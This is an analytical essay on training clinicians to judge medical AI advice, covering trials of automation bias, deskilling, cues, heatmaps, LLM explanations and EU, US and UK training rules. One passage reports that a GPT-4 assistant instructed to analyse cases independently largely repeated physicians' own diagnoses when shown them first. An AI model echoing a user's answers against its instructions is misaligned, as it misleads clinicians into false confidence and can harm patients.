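The Nairobi clinicians probably learned some medicine from AI Consult, but they may not have learned to recognize when it was wrong. An experiment with medical novices shows that people can learn one without the other. He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and tutor?*) taught 336 trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. All attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. In half of the workshops, the cases came with an AI system's outline of the nodule, its measurements and the probability of cancer. The trainees then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant, with or without the AI, which was right on 25 of the 30.

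| | Workshop without AI | Workshop with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when tested without AI | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when tested with AI | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Under-reliance rate | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 33.3% | 34.5% |

Trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop became slightly better at reading scans alone. They also rejected less of its correct advice, but accepted just as much of its incorrect advice. This raised their d-prime, the signal detection measure used earlier, from about 1.18 to 1.41, so they were better overall at telling correct advice from incorrect.

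He and colleagues argue that the workshop also helped trainees override the AI, because those who had seen it rejected more wrong advice when the AI's answer was counted as "malignant" only at a probability of 95% or more. This is not convincing, because the stricter cut-off raises the AI's errors from five to 13 out of 30 answers. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% and correctly called the scan malignant would count as having rejected wrong advice.

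Trainees can also learn from an AI tool by using it. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans and worked without it on the last 15. They were right on 87.7% of those last scans, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI. This gain depends on the AI being mostly right, since the volunteers in the tissue-sample experiment learned their AI's errors in much the same way. Higher overall accuracy can also hide a dangerous drop in the share of cancers found. In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI only during the test found about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for those who never had it, but their overall accuracy was higher because they raised far fewer false alarms.

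### When unaided skill declines

Experienced clinicians, by contrast, risk losing skills they already have. A clinician who can no longer read a scan well alone will struggle to catch the tool's errors, however much they know about them. In the earlier example of the portable films, a clinician whose accuracy fell to 70%, the same as the tool's, would gain nothing from knowing where the tool is weak.

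Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool that marks polyps during colonoscopy. The centres switched the tool on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

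The six-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months. The later patients were somewhat younger and more often male, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. The study had no comparison centre without AI. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

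A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

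The Polish study measured endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured endoscopists who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. If so, the Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days without prompts. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a moderate loss. At the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, the experienced group's rate would have fallen to about 23%.

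Early use of AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared AI-trained and conventionally trained endoscopists, and reported that the AI-trained group later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, so individual differences between them could easily explain the result.

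Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly audit clinicians' unaided performance, which would at least reveal a decline. In colonoscopy, randomised trials show that AI helps endoscopists find more adenomas, so patients examined without it during an audit may lose that benefit. Radiologists could practise without AI on archived scans, which would not put any patients at a disadvantage.

### When the software changes

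A vendor can make a clinician's knowledge of a tool wrong overnight without changing the model. Suppose the invented tool for collapsed lungs reads 1,000 films, 50 of which show a collapse. The hospital finds that the tool gives too many false alarms, so it raises the alert threshold from 30 to 50.

| | Threshold 30 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses marked, out of 50 | 47 | 40 |
| Healthy films marked, out of 950 | 150 | 50 |
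| Marked films that show a collapse | 24% | 44% |
| Unmarked films that hide a collapse | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Clinicians should now trust a mark more and the absence of a mark less. Someone who notices only that the tool gives fewer false alarms might reasonably, but wrongly, trust both more. Such changes are common in new systems. Penda adjusted its definitions of red and yellow during the first month of the study, after clinicians complained of unhelpful alerts. It also designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o.

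A better model can also make trained clinicians worse. The clinician in the earlier example, who is right on 80% of portable films, reached 92% overall by overruling the tool on them. Suppose an update makes the tool right on 94% of standard films and 90% of portable ones. A clinician who keeps the old rule now scores

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 80% = 91.2%

An untrained colleague who always follows the tool scores 93.2%. The update has raised the tool's accuracy by more than three percentage points but lowered the trained clinician's accuracy below the untrained colleague's.

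Clinicians would be slow to correct the old rule from experience alone. A clinician who overrules the tool on every portable film may never find out that it was right, and even one who finds out will need to see many successes to offset the failures they remember. A new fault that leads to missed findings is no easier to notice than an improvement.

The hospital can find out what has changed by running both versions on stored cases with known answers. The cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are the most urgent to teach, followed by those where an old warning no longer applies. The hospital could also run the new version silently for a few weeks, as Penda did for its comparison group, before showing its output to anyone. Clinicians then need a short notice of which rules to drop and which to learn, and some practice on the affected cases.

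General AI literacy goes out of date more slowly than tool-specific knowledge. A clinician who understands that a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses can work out what the change from 30 to 50 implies, though they still need the new figures. They also know to ask about thresholds after the next update. Disagreement logs have to record the software version too, because results from an old version may not apply to the current one. If the invented hospital took six months to collect its 30 disagreements on portable films and the vendor updated the tool every three months, each version would have only about 15 disagreements, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

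## Training compared with cues and workflow rules at the moment of decision

One argument for relying less on training and more on the software, or on rules for using it, is that retraining every clinician after a tool changes takes weeks. When a vendor changes an alert threshold, it can change the on-screen text in the same update.

The main argument for cues and workflow rules is that a course can tell clinicians to check a tool's advice but cannot make them do it late in a shift with patients waiting. When Qazi and colleagues registered their trial of on-screen cues, they listed time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the reasons physicians accept LLM advice uncritically. Knowing about automation bias removes none of these. Skitka's students were told that they must check the aid's recommendations, and they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. A cue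 appears beside the advice it concerns, and a workflow rule can go further by withholding the AI's answer until clinicians have entered their own.

The argument for training is that a cue helps only people who can interpret it. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion article, points out that an AI score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. It also warns about heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. A heatmap does not show why those parts led to the AI's answer, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

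Clinicians also need to know how seriously to take a warning. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of a tool's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in some trials, 80% of red lights mark a wrong answer. If only 10 answers in 100 are wrong, it turns red for 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so only 31% of red lights mark an error. A physician who rejects every answer marked red will then discard 18 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones, so the light is useful only to someone who treats red as a reason to check.

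Some cues have also failed. On-screen prompts to verify the automation had no effect on the pilots in Mosier's study, and clinicians in Nairobi left many red alerts unresolved until coaching began. According to RSNA, Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with false suggestions, recommends both cues and training, by showing users the probability of each output and teaching them how the system reaches its outputs.

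### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

The 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most direct test of whether cues protect physicians from wrong LLM advice. It gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had trained in using LLMs, and the trial's registration required at least 10 hours of instruction, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating output.

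The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. According to the registration, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them rated its own advice.

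| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | Above its benchmark accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

These rules make the colours stricter than they look. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% would average 83% and produce a red light, even though two of the three were above the benchmark. Three ratings of 95% would produce only orange. A physician who didn't know the rules might take orange to mean that the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

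Reviewers scored the answers without knowing each physician's group. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those averaged about 15 points. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in half the cases lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. The cues may therefore have prevented about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

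Both cues present the kind of tool-specific information an instructor might teach during onboarding, but they present it when the physician needs it. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, like a figure on an accuracy sheet. The traffic light estimates how reliable the advice is for the current patient, which an accuracy sheet can't do.

The same physicians saw both cues, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have helped them tell good advice from bad, since the benchmark figure was the same for good and bad advice. But the figure may have made physicians more suspicious of all of ChatGPT's recommendations, which would also raise scores when half the recommendations are flawed. The overall score combines flawed and correct cases, so it does not show whether physicians also rejected more good advice.

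The light also gave physicians the opinions of two other AI models, rather than just reminding them to be careful. A physician could have scored well by following it every time. That would be useful if the light were accurate, but the physician would have switched from relying on one AI output to relying on another.

The light may work less well on errors that GPT-5.1 makes itself, because the researchers inserted the ones it rated in the study. In practice it would be rating its own answers, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis might also lead it to rate that diagnosis too highly. The other two models could still flag the error, unless they had learned the same mistake from similar texts.

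Every physician in the trial had taken a course, so it shows that cues can add to training but not whether they can replace it. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the cues, or they might have gained less if the cues worked only because the trained physicians had already practised questioning an LLM's output.

### Whether the AI or the clinician goes first

Hospitals can also decide whether clinicians assess a case before or after seeing the AI's output. When Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists falsified AI output, this order made little difference to how often the radiologists followed the false advice. The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read the images unaided and record their impression before seeing the AI output.

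Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians consult AI before or after answering a case. The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI their answers and decided whether to revise them. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases.

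| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before using AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

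This does not show that it is safer for the AI to go first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians would usually have gained by moving towards its answer. With a less accurate tool, the same influence could lower their scores. Even in this study, physicians who answered first sometimes did worse after consulting the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12.

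Letting the physician go first had a different drawback, because the AI tended to repeat what the physician had written. Its instructions were to disregard the physician's answers and analyze the case independently. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI's agreement was therefore weak evidence that the physician was right. The software could avoid this problem by hiding the physician's answer from the AI until the AI had produced its own.

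The trial also offers some evidence that a tool's design can replace some training. It used the same cases and scoring system as the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points. In the new trial, physicians received a short demonstration and a reminder that the AI could be wrong, but no lessons in prompting. They only had to paste in the case, because the tool had built-in instructions.

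Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to this design, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Some of the improvement among those who answered first may also have come from reconsidering their answers. The study had no group that revised its answers without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

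### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation might help clinicians reject wrong advice by showing that the AI relied on the wrong part of an image or made a faulty inference. The largest of these experiments found little benefit. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to predictions alone, according to MDedge.

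AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.2 of those points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for in the explanations.

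Heatmaps appeared far more effective in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with both advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reports that with heatmaps, radiologists who saw the advice first followed false advice in 32 of 180 readings (17.8%), about half the rate without heatmaps. The rate with heatmaps was 17.2% when they read the images first. The least experienced radiologists improved most. When they saw the advice first, their rate fell from 41.7% without heatmaps to 20.0% with them.

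Expertise may be one reason for the different results. A breast radiologist can look at the highlighted tissue and judge whether it looks like cancer, whereas many of the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues were not image specialists. But expertise is not always enough for heatmaps to help. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that heatmaps made no significant difference to radiologists' errors on mammograms, even though the radiologists opened them in 83% of the cases where they were available.

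How the researchers created the errors may matter more. Pesapane's team changed the AI's category. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original analysis, clinicians could have noticed that it didn't match the false category. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis, so the two would usually match. Heatmaps that help clinicians catch altered recommendations might therefore be much less useful for catching real mistakes in a clinic.

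The order of the sessions could also explain some of the improvement. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, when reading the same mammograms for the third time, and familiarity may have made them more confident in their own judgement. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning clinicians to see explanations or not. They also had far more participants, so their result is better evidence of what explanations do when a model is biased.

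Heatmaps may help even less when a tool misses a cancer, because they may highlight little or nothing near it. In the NHS eye-tracking study, the tool did the most harm when it missed cancers, and AuntMinnie reports that the findings suggest it is important to adjust the alert threshold and reduce misses.

### Written reasoning from an LLM

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

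Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the brief answer. The figures on how often radiologists followed the advice cast doubt on Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

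| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when shown the step-by-step reasoning as when shown the brief answer. The reasoning seems to protect against this error only when compared with the list of diagnoses, which may have led radiologists to stop considering diagnoses that were not on it. Radiologists were also no less willing to follow a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images, but the result gives little sign that they used the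 written steps to check it.

Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. For a woman with a mass in one eye and tumours in her liver, the step-by-step answer identified melanoma of the eye, while the list of five diagnoses left it out. GPT-4 was right on one more of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning than with the brief answer. If radiologists diagnosed that case correctly 90% of the time with right advice and 20% with wrong advice, that case alone would add 3.5 points, about half of the 7.2-point difference.

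Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it did not do significantly better when they compared only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these cases with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. These cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

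The study therefore conflicts less with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues than its main result suggests. Neither shows that adding an explanation to an AI's advice makes clinicians much better at rejecting the advice when it is wrong. Training might help, for example by having radiologists practise checking each step against the images, but neither study tested this.

### Comparing training, cues and both

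A direct comparison would randomly assign clinicians to a course, a cue, both, or neither. Suppose clinicians with neither accept 60% of wrong advice, those with only the course accept 50%, and those with only the cue accept 40%. If the benefits add up, clinicians with both would accept 30%. If they accepted 40%, the course would have added nothing to the cue, which would support the case for design. If they accepted only 20%, the cue would have helped trained clinicians more than untrained ones, which would support the reply.

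No published trial appears to have compared clinicians given training alone, aids at the moment of decision alone, both, or neither. The closest is the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who divided 92 radiologists among seven groups. Some saw only the AI's suggestions, and others could also open heatmaps and data about the features of each case. Further groups had these aids and first watched a video on the strengths of AI in medicine, its pitfalls or both. No group watched the video on pitfalls without also having the aids.

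The videos made no significant difference to errors either. But the groups averaged only 13 radiologists each, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. The video also taught general AI literacy only briefly, without practice or figures for the tool the radiologists were about to use.

When the radiologists in the mammography experiment disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. A course or cue that simply made them disagree more often would probably have lowered their accuracy.

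Comparisons between existing trials can't replace a trial with all four groups. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that LLMs may help physicians more when combined with AI literacy training or a collaborative workflow. But the trials behind that suggestion also differed in their physicians, models and health systems.

If the traffic light and benchmark figure added 7.6 points to trained physicians' scores and nothing to untrained physicians', the four-group trial would need about 400 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing the two cues separately as well would require more physicians.

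## What regulators and hospitals require staff to be taught

Hospitals have to decide what to teach long before anyone runs a trial of that size, and European Union law already requires them to teach something. The AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. A hospital that buys a tool for reading X-rays is a deployer. Four articles of the Act affect what the hospital's staff learn about the tool.

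| Article | Who must act | What staff should gain | Applies to AI medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Provider and deployer | General AI literacy, adapted to their work | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 13, instructions for use | Provider | Facts about one tool | 2 August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | The means to question and overrule one tool, and awareness of automation bias | 2 August 2028 |
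| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Competence and training to oversee one tool | 2 August 2028 |

The last three articles cover only high-risk systems. An AI medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including the triage of emergency patients, and the three articles apply to these uses from 2 December 2027.

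### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Providers and deployers must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and which people it will affect, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

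The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for small firms. Neither reason applies very well to a large hospital. A better argument for the change is that nobody has shown which literacy course would make a clinician sufficiently literate, or how an inspector could tell.

The amended duty leaves employers much freedom. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that they need no standardised course, outside certificate or AI officer, and that no authority will check their training in advance. It suggests that staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technical features and risks of the AI their organisation uses, and finally what their own role requires. The first stage is general AI literacy, and the second is close to tool-specific instruction. However, the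 suggested content is not binding, so a hospital could stop after the first stage and still argue that it had taken a measure.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions may be ineffective and insufficient, and that high-risk systems may need additional measures. This advice appears to predate the amendment, but the new wording gives no reason to think that reading the instructions is now more effective.

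Article 4 also covers general-purpose chatbots, which a physician may ask for a diagnosis even if the developer never sold them as medical devices. The high-risk articles will often not apply in such cases, leaving the literacy duty as the only one of the four that does.

### What the high-risk rules would add

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to supply much of the information needed for tool-specific instruction. The instructions for use must state the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The provider of the hypothetical tool that detects collapsed lungs would have to tell the hospital that accuracy falls from 95% on standard films to 70% on portable ones. Providers must also explain how to interpret the output, where relevant, and describe any changes to the system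 that they planned before its first official assessment.

Some gaps would remain. The provider has to report performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and a weakness that nobody has looked for may go unreported. The instructions also cannot include radiologists' own accuracy on portable films. Article 13 addresses the instructions to the deployer, so a complete and accurate document could stay in the hospital's purchasing department without any radiologist seeing it.

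*Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

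Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the students Skitka briefed most thoroughly knew about the bias and still followed many wrong recommendations. An official can check that a manual covers automation bias, but would find it hard to check whether a radiologist has it in mind at the end of a night shift.

The provider is also poorly placed to deal with some causes of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context. The radiology societies' joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, notes that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the AI's output. A provider can add a warning to its product, but working hours and staffing are under the hospital's control.

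Article 26 requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. It lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough by itself. A radiologist may have taken the course, for example, but still be unable to recognise when the tool has mistaken a skin fold for a collapsed lung. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to overrule the tool arguably lacks the necessary authority.

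The article does not specify how many people need this preparation. A hospital might train two supervisors to review the tool's performance every month and count them as its human oversight. That would be weak oversight for a tool that advises on individual scans, because the radiologist reading the scan is usually the only person who can catch an error before it affects the patient.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. These logs could supply part of the data for the disagreement audit described earlier, but a hospital that deleted them after six months would lose the record of many missed cancers before anyone discovered the cancers.

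### Why some tools may never be covered

Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also clarified an exemption for products already on sale. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly.

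If a vendor first sells the collapsed-lung tool in 2027 and a private clinic buys the same version in 2029, the clinic would not have to assign trained overseers under Article 26. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, but a smaller change could also affect what clinicians need to know. For example, raising an alert threshold from 30 to 50 might not count as significant, yet it would change what an unmarked film means.

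The AI Act's rules for medical devices could become weaker before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. It can limit Articles 13 and 14 in this way, but not Article 26.

A separate proposal to reform the EU's medical device law would go further. According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, it would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. AI devices would then no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later restore some of them. The Act's current wording exempts high-risk products in that part of the list from almost all of its provisions, including all four articles in the table. Hospitals would still have a literacy duty for chatbots, but apparently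 not for AI medical devices.

The reform is not yet law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, describes the position the European Parliament's health committee adopted on 3 December 2026. The committee supports removing requirements that duplicate device law and wants the Commission to propose rules adapted to medical AI. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices. Depending on their wording, such rules could preserve something like Article 26. Hospitals planning training now can't be sure which duties will apply in 2028, but they will need competent users under any of these versions.

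### Guidance in the United States and Britain

US federal rules have mainly covered the information supplied with a tool. In January 2024, the office that certifies electronic health record software published a rule called HTI-1. It required developers of certified software to let users see facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as its intended use, the data behind it, its measured performance and the uses to avoid. The rule did not require hospitals to teach clinicians what these facts meant. In December 2025, the office proposed removing the disclosure requirements, so a hospital that bases its lessons on this information should check what its vendor still has to provide.

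Like Article 13, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices would give instructors material to teach from. It recommended that manufacturers describe a device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations in the labelling, and it included an example of a model card, a short summary of these facts. But FDA guidance is not binding, and labelling does not show that anyone has learned from it.

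In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued joint guidance that included education and training among seven elements of responsible AI use. It recommended both general AI literacy and training suited to each person's role and tools. The guidance was voluntary and not a condition of accreditation.

In 2022, Britain's NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, then the body responsible for training NHS staff, published two reports on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. They argued that clinicians need the appropriate level of confidence for each case, which is sometimes low, rather than simply more confidence. This is close to the idea of calibrated trust. The second report separated foundational learning about AI from product-specific learning and divided the workforce by role, since someone who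 commissions AI for a region needs different knowledge from a nurse who uses one product every day.

This division would let a medical school or professional body teach the foundations once and refresh them occasionally, while the hospital teaches each product when it arrives and again when it changes. But the reports were recommendations and did not specify who would pay for the product training. A national body can write one foundational course for everyone, but each hospital would need its own product lessons, based on figures it may not have.

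The radiology societies' joint statement also covers both kinds of learning, though less explicitly. The societies call it essential to teach radiologists and other users the principles, limits and risks of AI. They also recommend testing a model's accuracy on the population it will serve before clinical use, and monitoring it for changes afterwards. They present these as quality checks on the software, but radiologists need the results for tool-specific instruction. If a hospital shows the results only to its IT department, its radiologists don't learn how accurate the tool is on their own patients.

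### How much training users receive

Published projects seem to fall far short of this advice. Tene, Vique López and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of AI in oncology*, reviewed 16 studies from 2019 to 2024 and concluded that most implementations gave users little or no formal training. Their summary lists "no formal training" for 13 of the 16.

The count is much weaker evidence about hospitals than it appears, because most of these studies had no clinicians to train. In several, researchers asked a chatbot questions and experts rated its answers. One study turned six textbooks on breast cancer into data for a language model, and another built a library of mammograms. Four gave chatbots to patients. Two of the 13, a survey and a set of focus groups, did not introduce a tool.

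In two studies, surgeons clearly tried out an AI system themselves. One system marked nerves in videos of bowel surgery, and the other marked blood vessels during liver operations. Researchers in both studies introduced the system with only a brief explanation or demonstration. Because the systems were prototypes, we can learn little from these introductions about how a hospital would prepare staff for a tool in routine use.

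In the review's survey of 95 healthcare professionals in six European countries, about 73% had never used AI in cancer care. Tene and colleagues treat this as a sign of missing training, but those respondents may not have had a tool to use. The figure would also be out of date for chatbots, which have spread quickly since. In the focus groups, 24 radiation medicine professionals at one Canadian cancer centre expected to need training in interpreting the AI's output and in keeping up the skills that complement it. A hospital that plans its training around the product can easily overlook the second need.

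A better survey would ask clinicians who use a particular tool how long their introduction to it lasted, whether it gave accuracy figures for different kinds of patients, whether they practised on cases the tool got wrong, and whether anyone tested them afterwards. It should also ask the hospital the same questions, since a manager may count an emailed link to the manual as training when a radiologist would not.

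Some hospitals invest in long programmes, such as the 56-hour staff course described earlier, but the number of hours does not show whether staff have become better at judging AI advice.

### Proof of attendance and proof of competence

None of the four EU articles expressly requires a hospital to show that clinicians make better decisions after training. For Article 4, the Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the training's type, content, length and participants. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, and says good records would help the organisation defend itself. Before the amendment, the European Commission also accepted internal records and did not require certificates, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

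Records of this kind show that staff attended. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends regular evaluation of whether the training has met its objectives, but the employer chooses those objectives. A hospital that wants every radiologist to know what automation bias is can check this with a five-question quiz. But if the objective is for radiologists to reject more of the collapsed-lung tool's wrong answers on portable films without rejecting more of its right ones, the hospital has to test their decisions.

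The evidence for Articles 13 and 14 concerns the product. An inspector can compare the instructions with the list in Article 13 and check whether the software lets a user understand and override its output. Article 26 comes closest to requiring evidence about the clinician, because it requires competence as well as training, but it sets no test or pass mark. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these could specify what evidence of competence a hospital should keep.

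A hospital could set its own test with archived films. Suppose each radiologist reads 20 films with known answers, ten with right advice from the tool and ten with wrong advice, and must reject the wrong advice on at least seven films to pass this part. The hypothetical clinician from the earlier example, who rejects 40% of wrong advice before training, would pass about 5% of the time. After the course on recognising the tool's weak cases, the same clinician rejects 65% and would pass about half the time. Many people whom the course had helped would therefore fail. The hospital would also need a pass mark for the ten films with right advice.

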